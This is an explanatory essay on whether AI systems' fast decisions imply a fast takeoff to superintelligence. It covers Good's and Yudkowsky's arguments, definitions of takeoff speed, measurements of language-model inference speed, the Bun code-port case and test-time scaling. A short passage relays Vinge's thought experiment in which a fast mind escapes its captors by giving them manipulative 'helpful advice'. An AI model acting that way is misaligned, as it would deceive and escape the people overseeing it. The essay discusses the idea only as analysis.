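# Whether fast AI decisions imply a fast takeoff to superintelligence

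## Stating the argument from speed

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over designing AI systems, and each improved generation makes the next round of improvements better or faster than people could. The expected endpoint is superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers use "takeoff" for the period between about human-level general capability and superintelligence, and they have disagreed for decades about how long it would last. One reason to expect a short takeoff is that computers are fast. AI systems already make many kinds of decisions in a fraction of the time a person needs, and a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a researcher would seem, at first sight, to do a thousand years of research in one year.

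### From better designers to faster ones

The classic statement of the idea barely depends on speed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

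Good expected computers to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's. But he also thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations running at once, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a page of extracts from his article. Skill at design drives the intelligence explosion he described, and a machine that designed faster than people but no better would not meet his definition of ultraintelligence.

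Speed becomes central in a version of the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, published online in 1996. (The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published equations for the same idea in 1985.) *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reprints Yudkowsky's short derivation in full. The derivation starts from the trend, familiar at the time, that computing speed doubles every two years. The trend comes from engineers' work, so Yudkowsky restates it as a doubling every two years of work. He then supposes that the engineers are programs running on the computers they improve. Two years of work is then two years as the programs experience them, which takes less calendar time on faster hardware.

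The rest is arithmetic. Once the AI researchers match human ones, their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then run twice as fast and need one year for the next, six months for the one after, then three months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After $n$ doublings, the researchers run $2^n$ times as fast as at the start, and $4(1 - 2^{-n})$ years have passed. After ten doublings, they are 1,024 times as fast, and infinitely many more doublings fit into the roughly day and a half left before the four-year mark.

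At every stage in the series, the researchers are the same minds running on faster machines, and they are no cleverer than before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a "speed explosion" from Good's intelligence explosion and points out that either could happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other if both happened.

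Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky's 1996 web page later carried the label "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends. The derivation is still useful because it is the simplest form of an inference that people continue to make about AI systems that write code or run experiments quickly, and it is short enough that its assumptions are easy to find.

### The links in the chain

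There are five of them, and the inference fails if any one does.

The argument requires the system to be fast at AI research. Yudkowsky assumes this by stipulating that his AI researchers match human ones on the first day. A real system might choose a chess move or spot a fraudulent payment in milliseconds and still take as long as a person, or longer, to produce a usable research result, counting failed attempts and checking.

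The argument then requires speed to produce better thinking, or at least more of it. Chalmers assumes that a system does not become more intelligent merely by running faster. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge illustrates the difference in *Technological Singularity* with a dog's mind running at very high speed, and he calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity. But more thinking may be enough, since Yudkowsky's series requires only that ordinary engineers finish ordinary work sooner.

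For the argument to work, thinking must also be what limits the pace of research. When Yudkowsky's 1996 derivation shrinks two years of work to one, it also halves the time it takes to build a chip factory, make the chips and test them. The derivation includes no bottlenecks, meaning steps that faster thinking does not shorten. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, written before 2018, Yudkowsky asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed computers from 2018. He said he could not answer because he did not work there. Those engineers use computers as tools and still think at human speed, so the case differs from the one in the series, but it bears on how much of chip design waits on computation.

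The argument also requires faster research to improve the system that does the research, and by enough to keep the process going. Chalmers calls the general form of this assumption the proportionality thesis, and regards it as the most crucial one in Good's argument. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His example of how it might fail is a run of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains would compound to a total of only about 21%, however many generations followed and however quickly.

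Finally, the argument requires that no limit to improvement be close. Chalmers grants that physics sets limits somewhere but thinks it unlikely that human processing is near them. How far away the limits must be depends on the assumed rates of improvement. In his combined version, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, and he elsewhere offers a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. Reaching that threshold in 10% steps takes 49 generations, by which point the machines would run about 560 trillion times as fast as at the start. With larger gains in intelligence per generation, they would reach the same threshold at a far lower speed.

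### What counts as fast

People who argue about takeoff often mean different things by "fast". According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The French AI-safety centre CeSIA describes a takeoff as slow if capabilities improve gradually over months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate. For judging the argument from speed, it is more useful to call a takeoff fast if general capability goes from about human level to far beyond it in less than a year, a much looser definition than Bostrom's.

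The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, measures takeoff by world economic output instead. On his definition, which AI Impacts also quotes, takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The word "slow" can mislead. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hutter quotes, puts the doubling time of the world economy since the Industrial Revolution at about fifteen years, so Christiano's slow takeoff begins with growth nearly four times as fast as that and later reaches fifteen times as fast. Slow and fast takeoffs both end in explosive growth but differ in what comes before it. Christiano expects that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, because that is easier, and that this version would already transform the world.

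The two measures can classify the same events differently. AI systems below human level might spread through the economy and double output in four years, after which reaching superintelligence takes another eight months. That takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition but fast by the one-year threshold. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the opposite can also happen. An AI sector that grows steadily from a tiny base hardly affects world output until it is about to dominate it. Output may then double within a year with no four-year doubling beforehand, even though the technology advanced gradually throughout. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects more broadly that economic growth is an overrated measure for these questions.

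CeSIA also distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, meaning whether capabilities rise smoothly or in jumps. A smooth takeoff can still be over in ten months, so evidence that progress has had no sudden breaks so far is evidence about continuity but does not show how long a takeoff would last.

### Two senses of "unbounded"

In the four-year series, speed passes every finite value before a fixed date. Hutter uses "singularity" for this kind of infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid but finite rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. Chalmers similarly distinguishes a strict sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, from a core sense, which is Good's process whether or not anything goes to infinity.

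Hardly anyone defends the strict version as a forecast. Both Hutter and Chalmers expect the laws of physics to rule it out. Whether intelligence becomes infinite also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Hutter illustrates this with chess, where a perfect strategy exists in principle. If perfect play has the value 1, a program's intelligence $I$ could rise steadily and reach 1 at a certain moment. Measured as $1/(1-I)$, the same program's intelligence would go to infinity at that moment, though it would play exactly the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible.

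The practical sense is the one that matters to someone deciding what to prepare for. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an explosion as a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole. That would be momentous even if growth levelled off soon afterwards. Exponential growth cannot last forever, but this counts against the practical claim only if growth levels off before AI reaches that point.

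### Three bounded accounts

There are three main ways to accept that AI systems are, or will be, enormously faster than people and still reject the conclusion.

One response is that such systems stay limited in scope. Hutter's example is IBM's Deep Blue, which may have been the best chess player on Earth but could do nothing else. There might be many such systems, each superhumanly fast in its own domain, without there ever being one that could take over AI research as a whole. On this account, the argument fails at its first step because the systems' speed doesn't extend to the whole of AI research.

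On a different account, the systems are general and think fast, but research speeds up by much less than their thinking does, either because experiments and construction still take time or because each further advance takes more effort than the last. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, illustrates the rising effort with computer chess. Playing strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win 64% of the time, rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the point about time, arguing that scientific and engineering projects do not run on a scale of hours or days, though it allows that running an emulated human mind faster than real time might change this to some degree.

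The remaining account limits the final level of intelligence. AI research might accelerate as the argument says and then stall, because intelligence has a maximum or because gains beyond some point become too small to matter. Hutter observes that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, nobody can play more intelligently than the optimal strategy, and a speed explosion would change nothing. But if the limit lies far above human ability, this account is compatible with everything that people fear or hope for from superintelligence.

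The three can overlap, and a gradual takeoff is not necessarily any of them. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Hanson as the original gradualist against Yudkowsky, and Christiano as his successor, yet Hanson's forecast, as Hutter relays it, has a virtual economy that doubles every month or possibly every week. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance when that article appeared. Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers represent the case for the explosion itself. Chalmers defends a slower version in which "soon after" means within decades, and he allows that disaster, or a decision not to proceed, could prevent it. In Chalmers' summary, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose made an older case for limited scope by denying that a computer could ever emulate human cognition. Princeton CITP and *Critique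 of Superintelligence Part 2* argue for a limited effect. Hutter takes a limit on the final level seriously but does not commit to it. He doubts that humans are already near the top, but says that he cannot rule it out.

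## Measuring how fast an AI system decides

The argument from speed depends on a figure for decision speed, which is how fast a system reaches a decision or finishes a piece of thinking, in clock time, compared with a person doing the same. Figures for language models range from about 2 times human speed to about 10 million times, mostly because people time different things.

### Clock rates

The largest figure, a ratio of ten million, compares components. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, gives biological neurons a peak rate of about 200 operations a second and a modern microprocessor about 2 billion. Bostrom drew the fairly narrow conclusion that the brain relies on doing a huge number of things at once and handles badly any problem that doesn't split up that way, because it can fit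 at most about a hundred sequential steps into a second.

One tick of a processor accomplishes far less than a thought. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates how long a language model takes to produce each token (a word or a piece of a word). A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about once a nanosecond. Nvidia's A100 takes at least about 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices, and about 100 microseconds if they are large enough to use the chip well. A typical model does about 200 of these large multiplications in sequence for each token, so it takes 20 milliseconds per token and produces 50 tokens a second. A comment below the post converts this to roughly 20 words a second, compared with one word a second for a person typing quickly. By that measure the model is about 20 times as fast as the person, far less than the ten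 million times that clock speed suggests.

The same comment puts the gap at ten billion or more for multiplying 32-bit numbers, so no single ratio covers both tasks. Another participant objected that chips with a dedicated circuit for every connection in a network could run about a million times faster than a brain. That participant estimated that a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, the A100's successor, and someone replying doubted that signals could cross that much silicon quickly enough. Because the design is hypothetical, the hardware ratio is at best a distant limit and does not describe the speed of present AI systems.

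### Timing a model from outside

A user of a language model waits while the model processes the prompt, and then while the output arrives token by token. The total wait is roughly the time to the first token plus the number of tokens divided by the output speed. Chat services typically aim for a first token within half a second to two seconds, and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each token after that, according to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026).

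For models that reason at length before answering, output speed alone reveals little. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* has timings for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Users can choose among five levels of effort:

| Effort | Score on the Intelligence Index | Tokens per second | Seconds to first answer token | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
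| Low | 43 | 49 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 46 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 48 | 36.7 | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 47 | 96.5 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 45 | 200.4 | 19.2 |

Output speed hardly changes from row to row, while the wait for an answer grows 65-fold. At 45 tokens a second, a 200-second wait is enough for about 9,000 tokens of reasoning. The speeds also vary over time with the provider's load and settings. In early September, Artificial Analysis measured 54 tokens a second at the maximum setting.

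An AI system's speed therefore means little unless we also know the quality of its answers. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recalls that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the top players only if they had orders of magnitude more time.

Artificial Analysis equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages, so at 46 tokens a second Astra writes about four pages a minute. If a page holds 500 words, that is around 35 times the fast typist's one word a second, somewhat above the earlier estimate of 20 times. Comparing it with typing understates the gap, since people compose more slowly than they type. The gap with reading is smaller. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls 50 tokens a second "not too far from human reading speed", but that overstates how fast people read, because 20 words a second is 1,200 words a minute.

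The better test is to time a person and a system on the same task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of long professional workflows on a desktop computer, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 steps per task on average. The median human time is about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra, with a score of 72.6%, and about 75 minutes for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with 65.7%. Astra would then be about 2.4 times as fast as the median person, and Sol about 1.3 times. These are the company's own figures from latency simulations, and they may compare an average with a median, so the ratios are rough. Still, they are a long way from 35. (The evaluation group METR's "time horizon", which often comes up in this context, measures how long tasks take people and not how quickly an AI system does them.)

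The 2.4 figure doesn't account for failed tasks. If the 72.6% is the share of tasks that Astra completes correctly (the benchmark also has a partial-credit score) and a person redoes the rest from scratch, the average task takes 40 minutes plus 27.4% of 96 minutes, or about 66 minutes. The advantage then drops to about 1.4, not counting the time spent finding out which tasks failed.

### One token at a time

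Most language models write one token at a time. As *Optimus* (2026) describes it, the model takes as input the prompt and everything it has written so far, produces one token, appends it and repeats. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the network, and pass 500 cannot start until pass 499 has finished, even on a second machine. Serial speed is the speed of one such chain of dependent steps, and running extra copies of the model does not increase it.

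In each pass, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. For a single user this takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the upper limit on speed is roughly the chip's memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates this limit for a range of chips. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes. An H100 moves about 3.3 terabytes a second, so the limit is 24 tokens a second. Storing each weight in four bits quadruples the limit. Actual chips can fall well short of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured an H100 at only 27% of its peak bandwidth when it ran a small model for one user, because launching each small operation also takes time.

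The obvious remedy is to spread the weights over many chips, so that each has less to fetch. But the chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the network. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time per token at short context lengths:

$$t = 2\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{reduce}}\,t_{\text{hop}}\left(\sqrt{N}-1\right)+\frac{p\,P}{N B}$$

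Here $N$ is the number of chips, $n_{\text{reduce}}$ the number of exchanges per layer (usually four), $t_{\text{hop}}$ the delay of one message between chips (about a microsecond), $P$ the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes per parameter and $B$ the memory bandwidth of one chip. Adding chips shrinks the second term and enlarges the first. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 80 layers. Fetching its weights on a single H100 would take 42 milliseconds if they fit. With 26 chips, fetching takes 1.6 milliseconds and communication takes 2.6, which gives the maximum speed of about 234 tokens a second. With 100 chips, communication alone takes 5.8 milliseconds and the speed falls to about 160 tokens a second.

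Beyond a certain point, spending more money does not make the model faster on that hardware. In Erdil's model, doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by only about 20%. He notes that chips from the company Groq, which have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, were generally only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based service.

Larger models also tend to run more slowly. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the speed of a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, falls with the square root of its size, so a model a hundred times larger runs at about a tenth of the speed. If more capable models have to be larger, each gain in capability reduces serial speed, whereas in Yudkowsky's series the same minds repeatedly double in speed. Sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token, slow down less with size. In Erdil's fuller model, the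 sparse DeepSeek-V3 reaches 215 tokens a second, against 122 for the smaller but dense Llama 3.1 405B.

Some methods relax the one-token-at-a-time order. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. If each drafted token has probability $\alpha$ of passing, Erdil puts the expected yield of a draft of $\gamma$ tokens at $(1-\alpha^{\gamma})/(1-\alpha)$, or about 3.4 tokens for five drafted at 80%. After accounting for drafting time, the realistic speedup is up to about a factor of two. Diffusion language models, the kind that *Optimus* is designed to serve, can fill in several tokens at once.

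In *Efficient LLM Inference*, an Nvidia study of physical limits, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) conclude that hardware designs can readily reach more than 2,000 tokens a second for a single user. Getting beyond 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or other advances in algorithms. By the comment's conversion, 2,000 tokens a second is about 800 times the speed of a fast typist. That would be a very large advantage, but still about four orders of magnitude smaller than the hardware ratio.

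### Why faster tokens cost more

Once a chip has fetched the weights, it can compute the next token for many users at nearly the same cost as for one, so operators process requests in batches. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. But larger batches add work to every pass, so each user waits longer for each token.

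Davies and colleagues show how steep the tradeoff can be between serial speed and throughput, the work that all copies finish per unit of time. In their model, a system of 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B can give one user 776 tokens a second. The same system can instead serve about 12,000 users at 28 tokens a second each, for a total of 337,000. This raises throughput more than 400-fold and cuts serial speed by a factor of 28.

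Commercial providers compromise between speed and cost. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil calculates an efficient compromise of 61 tokens a second, half the maximum speed, at $1.31 per million tokens. He also finds that observed prices are consistent with customers valuing a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, so buyers already pay a good deal for speed. Astra's 45 to 49 tokens a second probably reflects a similar compromise. A laboratory could run its own models faster than it serves them to the public, but it would get fewer tokens from the same chips.

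Long tasks make speed even more expensive, because the chips have to fetch a stored record of the text so far along with the weights. For the model Mistral Large 2 at 100,000 tokens of context, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of this record for every new token, which Erdil estimates costs about $6 per million tokens. AI agents often reach such context lengths because they work through many steps and keep a record of them.

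### From text speed to task speed

Suppose an agent generates text 50 times faster than a person writes, uses ten times as many words to do the same job, and spends half its clock time waiting for tools such as compilers and web pages. If the person needs 100 minutes, the agent's writing would take 2 minutes at equal length. Ten times the words takes 20 minutes, and the waiting adds another 20. The agent finishes in 40 minutes, so the real ratio is 2.5. In general, with a text speed ratio $g$, a word multiple $k$ and a waiting share $w$:

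$$\text{task speed ratio}=\frac{g\,(1-w)}{k}=\frac{50\times 0.5}{10}=2.5$$

If one attempt in five fails, the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average. If a person also spends 10 minutes checking the final result, the total rises to 60 minutes and the ratio falls to about 1.7. Running a hundred such agents on separate jobs multiplies throughput by a hundred, but the first result still arrives after an hour.

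### The Bun port

A project from May 2026 provides real numbers for the same calculation. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days, about 50 automated workflows and up to about 64 copies of Claude at once. Sumner was the only engineer supervising, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

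Three engineer-years are 1,095 days for one engineer, about 100 times the 11 days. To see where the factor of 100 comes from, start with the 690 million output tokens that the project consumed. A single copy writing without pause at 50 tokens a second, about Astra's speed, would need 160 days. At 150 tokens a second, the speed that *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* (2026), an outside analysis of the project's history, assumes for Claude, it would need 53 days. If an engineer works 2,000 hours a year, the factor breaks down like this:

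| Source of the gain | At 50 tokens per second | At 150 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Faster work per hour | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Working nights and weekends | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Copies working side by side | 14.5 | 4.8 |
| Product | about 100 | about 100 |

The first row is probably too high, since it assumes the lone copy wrote continuously and never waited for a compiler or a test, although a lone copy might also have needed fewer tokens for coordination. On either assumption, serial speed accounts for a factor of less than five, because Claude wrote far more than the finished code. At the outside analysis' rate of about 430 tokens for 70 lines, the roughly one million lines of finished Rust come to about 6 million tokens. Claude wrote more than a hundred times that, mostly in reasoning, reviews, corrections and discarded attempts.

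Running many copies at once can make a system look faster than each copy is. At peak, the system produced 1,300 lines a minute, a rate at which the whole port would have taken about 13 hours. With 64 copies running, that is about 20 lines a minute each. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* overlooks the number of copies when it attributes the median gap of nine seconds between commits (saved changes) to the time Claude needs to generate text. With 64 copies saving to one history, a nine-second gap means that each saved its work about once every ten minutes.

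Copies could contribute so much because the job suited them. Anthropic notes in its guide to such migrations that the work splits into thousands of independent files, the old code serves as a specification, and existing tests show whether the new code is right. Research has fewer of these advantages, and adding parallel workers there brings its own penalty. Even in the port, some agents at first ran commands that disrupted the others' unfinished work. Sumner also had to keep the Rust compiler out of the writing stage because it takes minutes to run.

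The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two days and that most of the remaining time went into getting it to compile and pass its tests. Retries can take up even more of a project. Anthropic reports that Mike Krieger, who used Claude to translate another Anthropic program from Python to TypeScript, ran his entire migration three times and threw away the first two results.

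People were involved throughout. Sumner spent about three hours settling translation rules with Claude before any code existed, and he monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. The outside analysis attributes 88 of the 6,755 commits to him. After the merge, the team fixed 19 known regressions and went through 11 rounds of automated security review. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Code to include the port came out on June 17, 45 days after work began. Sumner estimates that a team of three would have needed a year. The port was 33 times as fast as that if timed to the merge, but about eight times as fast if timed to the Claude Code release. The one-year estimate is hypothetical, since Sumner writes that his team would never have done the port by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time.

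## Checking whether faster thinking is better thinking

The Bun port compressed about a year's work into a few weeks, but good engineers already knew how to do that work. Superintelligence is supposed to reach results that no human team would. Speed alone could produce it only if enough ordinary thinking would eventually lead to such results, and writers on the subject have argued since the early 1990s about whether it would.

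### The sped-up dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a mind like ours that runs much faster "weak superhumanity". He argued that nobody could safely confine even this kind of mind. Suppose your captors keep you in a house and think a million times more slowly than you do, so a year for you is about 32 seconds for them. Vinge had little doubt that within a few of your years you could come up with "helpful advice" for them that would incidentally set you free.

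Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean more than a mind that runs faster. He found it hard to say what it would be like, so he imagined a dog's mind running at high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He left the question open, but added that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

Elsewhere in the essay, speed and quality are harder to separate. Vinge wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. That increase in speed came from a new mental ability, not from faster neurons.

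In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) argues against the singularity by noting that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, which a higher clock rate may not replace. Walsh still expects superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and doubts only that runaway growth will follow.

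Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that nobody has run the experiment. Animals have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, and a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. Dogs may lack the necessary brain structures, but Yampolskiy pointed to people who function almost normally with most of their brain missing, which suggests that brain tissue is more adaptable than it looks. This is weak evidence about dogs, because those people had human brains and grew up among humans.

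Yampolskiy's other two replies are more useful because they show what speed can do. He pointed out that an Intel 286, a processor from the early 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech, but a faster version could do it. That is true if somebody has already written the speech-recognition program, so that speed is the only thing missing. He also noted that most IQ tests have a time limit, so a faster thinker would score higher. But the extra marks would come from questions the same person could have answered with more time, and speed would not help with questions beyond that person's understanding.

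A simpler objection to Walsh's dog example is that the argument from speed starts with a system that already matches human researchers. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) observe in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that the possibility of emulating a human brain undermines Walsh's argument, and they cite Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that rate it would do about 2,700 years of mental work in a day. People achieved a great deal in the last 2,700 years, though it is doubtful that a dog would achieve much in that time. Walsh's argument therefore works against the claim that faster chips will turn a weak system into a strong one, but it is much weaker against the worry about a fast system that is already as capable as a scientist.

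In theory, speed can even replace quality. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation that a computer can. A mediocre mind could then reproduce a brilliant mind's thoughts by following the brilliant mind's program step by step. But it would first need the program, and finding one by blind search would take far too long. If a method has to try every combination of $n$ yes-or-no choices, there are $2^n$ cases, and running it a thousand times as fast lets it handle only about ten more choices in the same time. A better method might avoid most of the search. Walsh argues more generally that even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity.

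### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds a third possibility to Vinge's two. It distinguishes speed superintelligence, collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together, and quality superintelligence. Pablo and Leo's online encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence* defines the last as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by analogy with the gap between people and other animals.

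The summary also compares thinking faster with adding more people. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner. Ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. A group can work in parallel only on tasks that split into parts, and it loses time to communication. A fast mind therefore seems able to do anything a comparable group can, with one exception. *Superintelligence 5* notes that members of a group often know different things and approach problems differently. Identical copies of one AI system have much less of this advantage and are also likely to make the same mistakes.

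Bostrom says that the forms differ in direct reach, meaning that each is best at different tasks. But he thinks that any of them could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. This is the strongest reason for thinking that speed might be enough. A fast human-level mind could use its extra time to design a cleverer mind, even if thinking faster did not make it cleverer itself. However, it could have this indirect reach and still take a long time to succeed.

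Chalmers gives speed a similar supporting role. His case for superintelligence rests on "extendible" methods of making intelligent systems, which people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. He thinks machine learning and artificial evolution probably qualify. Brain emulation does not clearly qualify, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. He allows that emulated brains on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might get to greater-than-human AI much sooner than people would, but they would still have to find another method to do it. Later in his argument, speed is only a reason to expect the steps beyond human level to follow quickly, while other premises support the claim that intelligence will keep increasing.

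Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It requires a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, where systems with more of the ability are better at creating systems with more still. That ability must also correlate with others we care about, such as the ability to do science. We can then ask directly whether a faster system is better at the self-amplifying task. A programmer who works ten times as fast writes more programs, but the argument requires some of those programs to be better at programming than the programmer is.

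### Speeding up the thinker, the world or both

Hutter imagines an agent interacting with an environment and changes the speed of each. If both run twice as fast, their interactions stay the same, and nobody could detect the change without an outside clock. People living in a simulated world, for example, would not notice a move to faster hardware unless they could see our world. In that case, we would seem to slow down, but we would not seem any less intelligent.

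If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each action it takes. Hutter compares this to having colleagues who start responding instantly. The agent's decisions become better informed if it has enough computing power to process the extra information. But the agent is now slower relative to its environment, so it has less time to think about each decision.

The reverse case, in which only the agent speeds up, is the one that matters for AI. The agent can reason more about each observation, but observations seem to it to arrive more slowly. A chemist who gets one experimental result a day and starts thinking ten times as fast has ten days' worth of thought for each result. She might find a flaw in her design on the second day and think of a better experiment on the third, but by the tenth she has probably learned all she can from the result and is waiting for the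 next one. Hutter expects more thinking to lead to better decisions. He thinks limited information might restrict the improvement, but he considers this limit much less clear than the one on how much information a slow agent can absorb.

Whether extra thinking helps depends on the program. Many AI methods are "anytime algorithms", which produce better results the longer they run. According to Hutter, some of them reach the best possible answer in simple, well-defined settings, usually search and planning problems, but level off below it in more realistic settings, usually learning problems. A theoretical agent called AIXI would make optimal decisions in any setting, but only with infinite computing power. Running another kind of program faster might only produce the same answer sooner. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent, and does not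 settle it. If there is a deadline, the faster one may be the only one that answers in time, but otherwise neither is better.

Hutter also sees no clear correlation between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is. If extra computing power only adds individuals to a simulated society, each one stays as limited as before. The larger society may still invent more per year, and one could regard it as a single organism that is growing more intelligent, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant.

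### Spending the time on one answer

Language models have made parts of this dispute measurable, because users can make the same model think for longer. This increases its test-time compute, the computing power a trained model uses to answer a question. A model that becomes ten times as fast can write ten times as many tokens before the same deadline, so greater speed can produce any improvement that comes from extra tokens.

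*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic ways a model can use extra computation when answering a question. It can extend a single chain of reasoning, which requires serial speed. It can produce many complete attempts and choose among them, which requires only throughput because copies can work in parallel. Or it can search by scoring unfinished solutions, continuing the promising ones and dropping the rest.

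In a single chain of reasoning, an early misconception can spoil everything that follows unless the model notices it. Longer chains also have more chances to go wrong. If every one of $r$ steps has to be right and each is right with probability $q$, the whole chain succeeds with probability $q^r$, a formula that appears in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026). At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Additional steps therefore help when they catch errors or explore alternatives, but lower the chance of success if they only add more steps that have to be right. Search can make better use of computing power than blind repetition, but only if it scores the possible paths well. As Hariri and colleagues point out, once a search has dropped every path that leads to the right answer, further computation will not recover it.

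Measurements of accuracy against compute tend to show large early gains that shrink as compute grows. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute per question by roughly the same factor, until accuracy flattened. On easier mathematics tests, the curves flattened before $10^{16}$ operations per question. They flattened much later on AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Extra compute did not help with problems that were beyond a model. Each point on these curves is a different model, so the curves combine the effect of longer thinking with that of a better or larger model.

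*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tests whether more thinking improves answers by giving the same models different token budgets, from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. With 500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 28.2% of 60 AIME problems and s1-32B solved 24.8%. As the budget grew, accuracy rose more and more slowly, peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell slightly. The curve's shape matters more than the position of its peak, because these are small models from early 2025 and larger ones can use far more tokens before they stop improving.

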